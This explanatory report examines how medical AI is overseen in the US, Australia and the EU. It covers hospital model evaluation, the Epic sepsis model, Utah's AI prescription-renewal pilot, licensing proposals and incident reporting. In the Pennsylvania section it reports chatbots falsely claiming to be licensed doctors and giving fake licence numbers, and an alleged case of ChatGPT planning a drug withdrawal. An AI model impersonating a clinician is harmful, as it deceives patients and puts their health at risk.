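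One study found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health records. Of these, 82% had evaluated at least a few of their models for accuracy on their own data, 74% had done so for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after installing them. Fewer had checked most or all of their models: 71% for accuracy, up from 63% in 2023; 57% for bias, up from 44%; and 58% after installation.

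The differences between hospitals are larger than the change from one year to the next. This table shows the share of hospitals that checked most or all of their predictive models in 2024.

| Hospital | Accuracy | Bias | After installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
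| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Non-profit | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| Owned by state or local government | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Uses the leading supplier of health records | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another supplier | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Independent hospitals tested for accuracy slightly less often than in 2023, when the figure was 44%. Hospitals owned by state and local governments tested less often than private ones, so state or local ownership did not by itself lead to more testing.

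Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same survey to see how the checks overlap. Among hospitals with predictive models, 47% carried out all three checks on most or all of their models, and 33% carried out none. About three-quarters of hospitals used such models, so roughly a quarter of all US hospitals were using them without consistently making any of the checks. Of the hospitals that made none, 28% had already added generative AI, whose text is harder to score as right or wrong than a prediction.

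These numbers probably overstate how well hospitals evaluate their models. People responsible for the technology answered the survey, and nobody verified their answers. The survey didn't cover how large the tests were or whether hospitals stopped using models that failed. Some respondents did not know whether their hospital evaluated models for accuracy (15%) or bias (21%).

In 74% of hospitals, more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this with banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the same financial models. Dividing the job this way works if each group knows what the others have done, but none of the hospital groups has to answer to an outside authority for the result.

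### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, included a model for predicting sepsis in its software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that hundreds of US hospitals deployed the model before anyone had evaluated it independently. A University of Michigan team published an independent evaluation in 2021, using 38,455 hospital stays.

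The model's area under the curve was 0.63. This is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. At the alert level the team tested, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

Doctors and nurses had been using these alerts without realising how poor they were. According to the review, clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how a model performs across a population. A medical board that examined a single missed case would have had the same difficulty.

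The FDA had not reviewed the Epic sepsis model that failed. Approval would have added a check of the developer's evidence, but it would not have shown each hospital how the model performed on its own wards. In September 2022 the FDA listed software that warns of sepsis among the functions it regards as devices. Epic revised the model the same year and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own data before use. This adapted the model to each hospital, but it also gave hospitals part of the developer's work, and small hospitals have the least data and the fewest specialists to do it.

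### Who is responsible for what a system produces

The Australian Act creates offences for a "person" who does certain things. Some are strict liability offences, so a prosecutor need not prove fault or intent. In its 2025 review, the TGA asked whether these offences still identify the right person when a deployed AI system produces the prohibited result.

Advertising prescription medicines to the public is generally an offence in Australia. A clinic might install a chatbot that promotes one in answer to a patient's question, using words the developer did not write and the clinic did not know about. Stakeholders told the TGA that existing law could not properly assign responsibility in such cases. In its third finding, the TGA was more cautious and called for further review and consultation on whether the wording of the offences "continues to assign responsibility to the appropriate entity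 across the AI lifecycle". It singled out cases where AI replaces a service that people used to provide, and where the deployer was unaware of the output.

Strict liability makes this harder to resolve fairly, because a clinic might be liable for an output that only the developer could have prevented. Without strict liability, a clinic that knew nothing of the problem would often avoid liability. Either way, a court would have to stretch terms that Parliament wrote for people selling goods, and the TGA plans no new legislation to change them.

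### What two Australian states require

Some states have used their ownership of hospitals to set more specific rules. WA Health's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) took effect in Western Australia on 10 September 2025. It is mandatory for the state's public health services under the Health Services Act 2016 and covers both software they build and software they buy. Private organisations that treat public patients under contract have to follow it only if the contract requires it.

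WA Health's *Artificial Intelligence Standard* (2025) requires a health service to test a system with local data before using it, and to run a pilot if the remaining risk is moderate or higher. The service then needs a documented plan to detect falling performance and biased results. Suppliers must agree to declare any AI in their products, announce new AI features and let the customer opt out of them. These terms would help with the scribe that gains a diagnosis panel in an update, because the supplier would have to tell the hospital about the change.

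The standard has two weaknesses. It accepts synthetic data (artificially generated records) for the local test, which may then show little about real patients. It also makes the clinician the final decision-maker, "taking on the responsibility of the decision and assessed risk". The Epic case suggests that individual clinicians are badly placed to detect an inaccurate model, so monitoring by the service's managers matters more. The managers must submit a compliance return each year, and the health department can audit them at any time, but the policy sets no penalty for a breach.

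In New South Wales, the binding rules on AI apply to every state agency, while NSW Health's own *Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) is a practical guide that replaces no existing policy. According to NSW Health's *National and state requirements*, agencies have had to use the state's AI Assessment Framework since March 2022 and must submit a compliance plan each year. Agencies assess the risks of their own projects, though the riskiest may go to a state review committee. NSW Health also tells its staff that any decision to approve an AI tool within the health system must follow advice from a central AI advisory service. A small rural hospital therefore gets expert help that an independent American hospital would have to find for itself.

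techpartner.news' *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy* reports a further step: agencies must register all their uses of AI and refer high-risk ones to the committee. A complete register would let the state see which of its hospitals use a faulty product. The policy is not mandatory for third-party suppliers, and neither state's rules for its public health services extend to private general practices.

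### A voluntary certificate in the United States

The Joint Commission, a private organisation, accredits many US hospitals, which can use that accreditation to show that they meet Medicare's conditions. In 2025 it published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance notes that AI tools may not undergo consistent external review, especially in the hospital where they are used. It advises hospitals to ask suppliers how they tested a tool and whether they will validate it on a representative local sample. Hospitals should then monitor the tools they use, and do so most often for those that influence clinical decisions.

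The Joint Commission (2026) launched a certification for hospitals' use of AI on 1 June 2026. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* describes the five areas it covers, including governance, data management and staff training. The certification does not validate individual products. It is voluntary, so a hospital without it keeps its accreditation and Medicare payments.

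Hackensack Meridian Health, New Jersey's largest health network, was the first to earn Responsible Use of AI certification, according to its *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026). Large networks already test their models more than independent hospitals do, so the scheme may at first certify the organizations that need it least.

### Whether the hospital is the right place to check

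Many researchers would defend leaving these checks to hospitals. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating healthcare AI, argues that a meaningful evaluation must use the setting and patients the hospital intends the tool for. It attributes most failures of predictive performance to differences between the patients in the evaluation and the patients the tool is actually used on. Gulamali and colleagues cite sepsis software that reduced deaths in one setting and had no effect in another. If results vary this much, a national authority cannot certify in advance that a tool will work everywhere.

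This is a good argument for testing on local data, but a weaker one for leaving each hospital to design, pay for and judge its own test. One reason is that a small hospital may have too few cases to measure a tool's accuracy well. Suppose that a sepsis alert really detects 60% of cases, and that the hospital treats 50 cases in a year. By chance alone, it could easily measure a detection rate anywhere between about 46% and 74%. The hospital could not reliably distinguish a good tool from a mediocre one, and a test for bias would divide those 50 patients into even smaller groups.

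Limited capacity is the other reason. Gulamali and colleagues warn that if the law simply required local validation, hospitals without the staff to do it would have to go without AI. They want governments to fund support first, through a network in which well-equipped centres help smaller hospitals choose, test and monitor tools. They cite as a precedent the federal programme of regional centres that helped medical practices adopt electronic records. By 2014, 89% of participating practices had adopted them fully or partly, against 58% of others. Practices chose whether to take part, so the difference probably overstates what the centres achieved. Gulamali and colleagues are piloting the network they recommend.

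Shared testing would also help with small numbers, since fifty hospitals could together produce a result that none could produce alone, but they would have to share their findings. In the United States and Australia, no general rule requires a hospital to report a disappointing test result to the device authority when nobody has been hurt. Hundreds of hospitals held records that could have exposed the Epic model's weakness, but it took one university team to analyse its own records and publish the results.

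## AI that does a clinician's work

The tools described so far leave a professional between the software and the patient, at least on paper. A doctor signs the note that an AI scribe drafts, and a nurse decides what to do about a sepsis alert. Some newer systems question a patient, reach a conclusion and act on it without a professional. Such a system looks like a device for the FDA to review because it diagnoses or treats disease. State law defines the practice of medicine by much the same activities, so the system, or the company that runs it, also looks like an unlicensed practitioner.

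The overlap between the FDA's regulation of devices and the states' regulation of medical practice could produce double oversight, or none if the FDA regards the use of an AI tool as medical practice and the states regard the tool as a device. In 2026, Utah waived parts of its licensing law so that software could renew prescriptions, while Pennsylvania sued a chatbot company under its licensing law. The FDA had not authorised any medical chatbot at the time of either action.

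### Utah's sandbox law

Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024, amended in 2026) created a regulatory sandbox for AI, open to any industry, and an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's Department of Commerce. The office can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" that lets a company use AI in a way a state rule would otherwise prevent, but the head of the agency responsible for that rule must also sign.

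A trial can last 12 months, and since the 2026 amendment the office may extend it twice, by 12 months each time. The company must show that it has the skill and money to run the trial, a plan for monitoring risks, and a product whose benefits to consumers may outweigh its risks. The office must audit the company regularly and can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. The state does not endorse the product by signing, and it accepts no responsibility for losses. Any law that the agreement does not expressly waive still applies.

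The second signature for medical trials usually comes from the Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the state's rules on doctors, nurses and pharmacists. A 14-member Medical Licensing Board advises the division. The sandbox law requires the office to consult relevant agencies but does not mention the board.

### What the state agreed with Doctronic

Doctronic runs a free chatbot that answers health questions, and it sells video visits with doctors for $39. It proposed that its AI renew prescriptions for long-term medicines, a task that takes up much of doctors' time. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) includes the company's proposal as a schedule. Despite its title, the agreement is a signed contract, with electronic signatures dated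 23 and 24 October 2025.

A patient first proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the old prescription label or the pill bottle. The software checks these details against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests, and whether the medicine is working. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah. The software may not start a new medicine or change a dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it back to a doctor.

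The agreement reduces the doctors' checks in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the event |
| Three | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals |

The agreement requires the company to measure things such as how often doctors agree with the software, but as signed it set no score that the software had to reach before moving on. The patient numbers are also small for detecting rare errors. If doctors found no dangerous renewal among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or one in 83. This estimate uses the "rule of three", which divides three by the number of cases to get the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval when no errors are found. After 1,250 patients without a dangerous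 renewal, the limit would fall to about one in 400.

Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits as evidence of the software's ability. The AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. The company's chief executive co-wrote the study. The study also tested a different task, because diagnosing a new complaint has little in common with judging whether somebody who has taken a blood pressure drug for six years should stay on it.

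In return, the division promised not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against Doctronic's renewals, and it relaxed several telehealth rules. It also promised not to discipline a doctor whose only role is to be the named prescriber and who does not deal directly with the patient. This last promise weakens accountability. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office answers worries about responsibility by saying that every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, and it tells the public that the licensing standards for those doctors are "untouched". But under the signed agreement, the division cannot discipline the doctor for lending that name. The office's list of changes to the contract does not include this clause.

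Patients keep their right to sue. Doctronic must send the office monthly reports, along with any user complaint or harmful outcome it learns of. It must also obtain any federal permission it needs, which leaves the question of FDA approval to the company.

### Which drugs the software could renew

The list of permitted drugs had about 190 entries and excluded controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and, according to the state, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Independent clinicians reviewed the list before launch, and the state removed several drugs on their advice.

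Several riskier drugs remained on the list, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the steroid prednisone, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards objected publicly. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the office proposed removing flecainide and tightening the conditions for others. Before renewing a blood thinner, the software would have to ask about signs of bleeding, and the patient would need current laboratory results on file and a visit to a doctor at about day 90. The laboratory requirement is hard to reconcile with the memorandum's statement that drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring were already off the list. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache pills.

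### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office on 20 April 2026, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, eight doctors and three physician assistants. They had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The state had time to consult the board, since it announced the programme on 6 January, more than ten weeks after the parties signed the agreement.

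The members objected on clinical grounds that a renewal is a medical decision, in which somebody has to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and ask whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without this assessment may spend months or years on outdated treatment. The board wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every proposal before it started. It also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override the duty to protect patients. It strongly recommended suspending the programme immediately, pending discussion.

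### The state's defence

The directors of the division and the AI office refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they argued that the legislature had told the office to run such trials, and that several medical professionals had rigorously reviewed this one before launch, which led to many changes. The pilot was still in phase one, so a doctor approved every renewal and patients were receiving the normal standard of care. The software could not handle controlled substances or change treatment, and patients had to see a doctor at regular intervals. The state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The directors denied that the state had any interest in a company's profits.

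They also said that the board's role was advisory and that it should have agreed on the letter at a public meeting, in keeping with the intent of the state's open meetings law. They then invited the board to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

This was a good answer to the charge that patients were in danger that week, but a weaker one to the board's main concern, because the agreement was designed to end advance approval by doctors after phase one. Outside clinicians had been consulted, but not the body the state had set up to give it medical advice.

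The May memorandum addressed the clinical question by arguing that ordinary renewals get less thought than the board implied. Covering doctors often approve them from a queue with little individual review, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. Utah already lets a pharmacist give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without asking the prescriber. If Doctronic had to obtain every patient's full medical record, the state would be holding software to a standard that several ordinary services do not meet.

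The office also considered the harm of doing nothing, citing estimates that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. The death estimate by itself gives little support to the pilot, since people stop taking medicines for many reasons that faster renewals would not change, including cost and side effects.

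The office acknowledged the weakness in its own comparison. Emergency doctors can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them, but a text conversation provides neither advantage. Past results are also most useful for long-term illness, which the pilot covers. The office still decided against strictly requiring records, because that would exclude many of the people the pilot was meant to help. It recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and record why any patients refused both.

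The memorandum also disclosed that Doctronic's published terms denied any liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the denial and lifting the limit for renewals made under the pilot. It now requires companies in its prescribing pilots to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to self-insure.

### What the first results showed

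About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported that neither the company nor the public had notified the office of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its software and doctors as no worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that deliberately attacked the system had found possible vulnerabilities, which the office thought posed little danger to ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

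TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the results Utah later published for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the remaining 9%. They thought 69% of the referrals were appropriate and 31% overcautious.

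Of every 100 requests, the software would have renewed about 65 with a doctor's agreement and between six and seven for which a doctor wanted more information first. In phase one, the doctor could ask for it before the patient received anything. In phase two, those six or seven renewals would go to the pharmacy, and a doctor would see them afterwards. Many would probably do no harm, but the percentages do not show how many.

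Two doctors reviewing the same file would also disagree sometimes, so the 91% agreement between doctors and the software is hard to judge alone. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation to the board, reports that doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. That is the right comparison, but the slides give no figures for it. Doctronic supplied the data, and the state has arranged for a third party to validate them. The trial had no comparison group of patients who renewed prescriptions in the usual way, so it cannot show whether patients did better or worse with the software.

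Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, argued in *JAMA Health Forum* that the contract left Doctronic's responsibility for injuries unclear, according to TechTarget. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company extends an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny again. The state's slides now list her as an adviser.

### The FDA's position

Utah cannot waive federal law, and the office accepts that the FDA keeps its authority over devices. The office's director, Zach Boyd, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the pilot relies on the state's own powers over professional practice. But federal drug law also requires a prescription to come from a practitioner "licensed by law", which is partly why the doctor's name on each renewal matters.

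Whether the software is a device is a separate question. It would be hard to fit within the exemption for decision support, because from phase two no professional reviews a renewal before the software sends it. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether the product in a later Utah pilot is a device, whether it needs FDA review, and whether it had permission before the trial began.

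The FDA has not publicly answered these questions by issuing a decision on the product. It has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). As with the products that its January 2026 guidance leaves alone, the agency has chosen not to use its legal power. Utah's AI office is therefore the only authority actively supervising the software, and the legislature has told that office both to protect the public and to encourage the technology.

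### Where the pilot stands in late 2026

The agreement's 12 months ended in October 2026. That month, the office's FAQ described any continuation as the office's decision and did not announce one. It still listed Doctronic among the renewal pilots, and it set out a slower route out of phase one. Each group of medicines now leaves phase one separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. A good overall average is therefore less likely to hide a problem with one kind of drug.

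The medical board also gained some influence by forming a working group on AI, which meets with the office regularly and comments on proposals before approval. About 40 proposals are awaiting evaluation, according to the slides.

Utah has meanwhile approved AI for more than prescription renewals. Legion Health has a refill pilot, and in October the state added three more projects. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that these three could eventually operate without human review. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor therapy. Nolla Health's software will diagnose mild to moderate acne from facial images and prescribe creams to adults who have not seen a doctor about it.

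The Nolla pilot supports part of Mello's warning. In April the state defended Doctronic's software by stressing that it could not start a new prescription, and six months later the state approved software that can. But the Nolla pilot has tighter rules than Doctronic's first contract. The software can choose only among approved treatments and must turn away pregnant patients and severe cases. The FAQ requires at least 95% agreement with doctors before care pilots of this kind can leave the first stage, and a serious adverse event returns every decision to a doctor. Nolla's first stage covers 100 patients and its second 500, according to ASCO AI in Oncology.

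### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

On 1 May 2026, ten days after Utah refused to suspend its pilot, Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies in a state court. The company runs Character.AI, where more than 20 million monthly users talk to invented characters, many made by other users.

The Pennsylvania State Board of Medicine's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description presented her as a doctor and the user as her patient. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times. When the investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired, the chatbot raised the possibility of depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess his need for medication, it answered that this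 was "within my remit as a Doctor". It then claimed to have a Pennsylvania licence and gave a false licence number.

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone without a licence to practise medicine or to "hold forth" as authorised to do so, for example by using a doctor's title. The board does not have to show that anybody suffered harm, and it is not asking for damages. If the court finds a breach, it must order the company to stop until it has a licence, which no chatbot company can obtain. Governor Shapiro's administration also announced that it was seeking a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues.

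Much may depend on who claimed that Emilie was a doctor. A user created the character, as the law firm Dechert points out, so the company could argue that Emilie is fiction and that any pretending was done by the user. That argument covers the character's title better than the licence number, which the company's own model generated during the conversation. The board argues that the company practises medicine by letting a character present itself to the public in this way. When Dechert discussed the allegations in June 2026, they were still unproven, and the case had produced no ruling on whether a chatbot's operator can practise medicine.

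A victory for the board would protect patients from only part of the problem. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes how Spotlight PA reporters tried popular companion chatbots and found bots on five other websites that also gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. An order against one company would not bind the others. A company could also comply by stopping its characters from claiming a licence while letting them give the same advice. The board argues only that the chatbot pretended to be a doctor, not that its advice was bad, and licensing law gives the board no ready way to test the quality of a model's advice across thousands of conversations.

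Seven other states have written new laws that ban AI therapy chatbots: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). Private plaintiffs have also made the licensing argument. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that parents allege ChatGPT in effect practised medicine by planning their daughter's withdrawal from an anti-seizure drug.

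The two states dealt with different conduct. Doctronic disclosed that it was using AI, verified its patients and was backed by doctors, while Emilie falsely claimed to be a doctor. Pennsylvania could have approved the first and sued over the second without being inconsistent. The states differ in who decides. A state agency in Utah judged whether software was fit to do a doctor's work, while a court in Pennsylvania will judge whether a company broke a law written for human impostors. The FDA, which has the most experience of testing medical products, decides neither question.

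### Licensing an AI system

One proposal is to license the software itself, which Utah's slides list as one of four long-term models. Under that model, the FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency" modelled on a new doctor's supervised years, and the licensing division would then enforce standards. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued in *Health Affairs* for a licensing framework with common standards of readiness, according to TechTarget. He compares it with the standardisation of medical training, which protected patients from untested practitioners.

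A licence would give a board direct power over the developer, which boards now lack, and a staged residency would resemble what Utah is already doing. Bressman's proposal would also replace company-by-company negotiation with a common test.

The analogy with doctors fails in several ways, though. A developer can replace a model overnight, so a board would have to examine every significant version or license the company instead, and either course would turn it into a product regulator. A fault in a model can also reach every patient who uses it, whereas a bad doctor harms only his or her own patients. Suspending the model's licence would cut off all of its patients at once, including any who have no other doctor, so a board might hesitate to do it. Most boards also lack staff who can examine a model. If each state set its own test, developers would face up to 50 of them, and the tests might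 conflict with the federal bar on additional state requirements for devices.

A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act, would divide responsibility differently. Introduced by Representative David Schweikert in January 2025, it would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe under federal drug law if a state statute authorised it to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. Doctronic's software would not currently qualify, because it has no FDA authorisation and Utah's law permits temporary waivers without giving AI a general right to prescribe. The bill does not settle who would monitor the system once it was in use or whom a board would discipline for a bad prescription. It will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

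The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards nationally, has a workgroup on AI. Its earlier guidance, from April 2024, puts responsibility on the doctor who uses an AI tool. That suits a tool that advises a doctor, but it gives boards little help when nobody reviews the output. The workgroup could draft a common standard so that each board doesn't have to write its own. But the federation cannot bind its members, and a board can apply a standard only within the powers its legislature has given it.

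### Sandboxes in other states

Texas, Arizona and Delaware have created their own sandboxes, and Massaro and Ernst expect that disputes like Utah's may follow there because it is unclear which state body oversees AI that treats patients. They also discuss the SANDBOX Act, a bill Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025 that would let developers obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years. Under such a law, a company might hold a state waiver of licensing rules and a federal waiver of product rules for the same system, so neither regulator would have applied its ordinary test.

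A good argument for sandboxes is that nobody can learn how autonomous software performs in ordinary care without letting it treat some patients, and a supervised trial with a fixed end is safer than an unsupervised launch. Utah has also published its contract, a letter from its critics and unflattering details about Doctronic's terms, so outsiders can check much of what the state did.

State-by-state oversight lets a company choose the state with the lightest conditions, and a state that wants investment has a reason to offer them. States can learn from each other's results only if they measure the same things, and Utah's own measures changed during the trial. No general rule requires a company that fails in one state to tell the next state it enters.

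### How Australia and Europe would treat such a system

The Australian boards that work with Ahpra register only people, so software could not be registered. The National Law mainly protects titles and restricts a few procedures, with no general ban on unregistered people giving medical advice. An operator whose chatbot claimed to be a registered doctor could commit an offence, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the operator acted knowingly or recklessly. If the chatbot gave the same advice without that claim, oversight would fall largely to the TGA, because the chatbot might be a medical device. State and territory medicines laws determine who may prescribe, so a trial like Utah's would need a state to change or waive its rules and the TGA to accept the product.

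EU member states also license people as clinicians, and EU law on cross-border care defines a prescription as one issued by a member of a regulated health profession. A government that wanted to let software prescribe would have to change its national law, and pharmacies in other member states would have no duty to recognise the software's prescriptions. The government could not waive the EU's medical device regulation, which requires a notified body's certificate for software that makes treatment decisions. The AI Act provides for national sandboxes, where a company that follows the agreed plan avoids fines under the Act, but taking part does not allow its software to practise medicine.

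## How reports of harm reach the authorities

An authority can recall a product, discipline a clinician or end a trial only once it learns that something has gone wrong. Utah required monthly reports from Doctronic as a condition of its trial, but few developers of medical AI have such a contract with a regulator. For most systems, authorities rely on reporting schemes that governments built for implants, drugs and hospital accidents.

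In the hypothetical sepsis case, a nurse finds that a patient has been deteriorating for hours and that the alert never sounded. She calls a doctor and later opens the hospital's incident system, an internal database where staff record errors and near misses. An entry of "antibiotics delayed" would be accurate but would give readers no reason to suspect the software. Even if she suspects the alert, she probably doesn't know that the developer updated it last week. The route from there to an authority that could order a correction differs by country.

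### Australia

Until March 2026, a hospital's quality manager usually told the company sponsoring the device about an incident, and the sponsor reported it to the TGA, within 30 days if it might have led to a death or serious injury and sooner if it had. Hospitals, clinicians and state health departments could report to the TGA themselves, but federal law did not require them to. An analysis published by Australia's Office of Impact Analysis (2025) found that hospitals usually record some information about device harms but may not pass it to the state health department, the safety and quality commission or the TGA.

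Manufacturers and sponsors sent 92.4% of the device reports that the TGA received in the year to June 2024. Williams, McKie and Cass note in *New mandatory medical device reporting* (2026) that the agency has estimated it may receive reports of only 5% of reportable events.

Vaginal mesh implants, which injured many women, made the reporting of device harms a political issue. In 2018 an Australian Senate inquiry recommended requiring doctors to report them. The government put the duty on hospitals instead, partly because experience in Canada and the United States suggested that organisations describe the device better and that clinicians have less paperwork as a result. Parliament enacted the duty in 2023, and it took effect on 21 March 2026 after a year of voluntary reporting. The TGA's guidance sets out three stages.

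| From | Devices | Events that hospitals must report |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2026 | High-risk: Class III devices and Class 4 laboratory tests | Deaths and serious deterioration, within 10 days |
| 1 April 2028 | Also medium-risk: Classes IIa and IIb, and Class 3 tests | Also near misses, within 45 days |
| 1 April 2030 | The same | Also treatment for serious harm from a device, within 45 days |

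Williams, McKie and Cass read the legislation differently and conclude that hospitals must already report near misses and treatment involving high-risk devices. The duty applies to public, private and day hospitals, but not to general practices or residential aged care. A chief executive who fails to report faces a personal penalty of up to $9,900 for each event.

Little medical AI falls under the first stage. Software that informs a doctor's or nurse's decision is normally in a class below III, so until April 2028 the hospital would have no duty under this law to report the sepsis alert's failure. If the TGA regarded the alert as predictive software, which Australia currently places in the lowest class, no stage would cover it. The TGA does encourage hospitals to report all device harms, whatever the class.

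The national and state governments share only some of their records. Some states collect reports from their public hospitals and send them to the TGA. But a hospital that has already reported to its state health department or the safety and quality commission has no legal duty to report to the TGA as well. This exemption saves hospitals from reporting twice, but the TGA's guidance does not require the department to forward the report for the exemption to apply.

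The TGA keeps these hospital reports in a separate database from those of sponsors and clinicians, and uses them to look for trends rather than reviewing each one. Hospitals must identify themselves, describe the device, name the manufacturer if they know it, and give the relevant dates and an account of the incident, which can be as short as "screw snapped". The unique device identifier, a code that can show which version of a program was in use, is optional. For urgent or unusual problems, the TGA asks hospitals to use the older channel, where its staff review the reports.

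The TGA received 37,540 reports between 2019 and 2023 and investigated fewer than 5% of them, according to the Office of Impact Analysis. The outcomes included 70 product corrections and 53 recalls. Many reports concern isolated events that need no response, so the low share is not in itself a failure. But with so few investigated, thousands of extra hospital reports will help only if the agency can pick out the important ones.

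### United States

Under the current federal rules on device reports, which date from 1995, a hospital must tell the FDA about a death but normally only the manufacturer about a serious injury. It has no duty to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, so if the nurse noticed the silent alert in time, the hospital could lawfully tell no one. The manufacturer must report any malfunction that it learns of if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. It usually has 30 days to do so, but only five working days if the public needs protection from an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Doctors and nurses may report to the FDA themselves, but federal law does not require it.

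American hospitals send only about 0.5% of the device reports in the FDA's database, according to *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*, which gives a range of 3.3% to 8.6% for Israeli institutions. The American figure understates hospitals' contribution, because some manufacturers' reports begin with a hospital's complaint. Still, American hospitals have been legally required to report for three decades without becoming a major direct source, and the same may happen in Australia.

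Many states also run their own systems for reporting serious events in hospitals. Minnesota, for example, requires hospitals to report a death or serious injury associated with a device that does not function as intended. Pennsylvania also collects reports of events that could have injured a patient but did not. State officials use this information to make hospitals safer, and no general federal rule requires them to forward it to the FDA. The nurse's report could therefore reach a state database without reaching the FDA, which could order the recall.

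### European Union

Incident reports in the European Union go to national authorities. The device regulation does not oblige health professionals to send them, but some member states do. Germany and France, for instance, require it for serious device incidents. Several European countries also have a person in each hospital who coordinates these reports, and their regulators told the TGA that this was one of the things that helped most.

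The regulation also provides for a common database, Eudamed, in which developers would file incident reports for national authorities and the Commission to see. Ong, Kale and colleagues reported in February 2026, in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, that the incident module was not yet in use and that each member state kept its own records. Four of Eudamed's six modules became compulsory in May 2026, but not the incident module. In Europe, then, national authorities hold the incident reports, and the Commission lacks a complete set.

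Developers in the European Union must also look for problems themselves. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Radiology, describes what this monitoring should detect in AI for scans, including declining performance, missed lesions and worse results in some groups of patients. A nurse could rarely detect any of these from one case. But the developer holds the data and is the first to judge whether a problem is serious enough to report.

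The AI Act's duty on hospitals to report serious incidents will matter most in member states that do not already require hospitals or their staff to report. For AI in medical devices, the duty starts on 2 August 2028, a year later than in the original Act. Zenner lists receiving these reports among the member states' tasks.

### What studies of AI device reports have found

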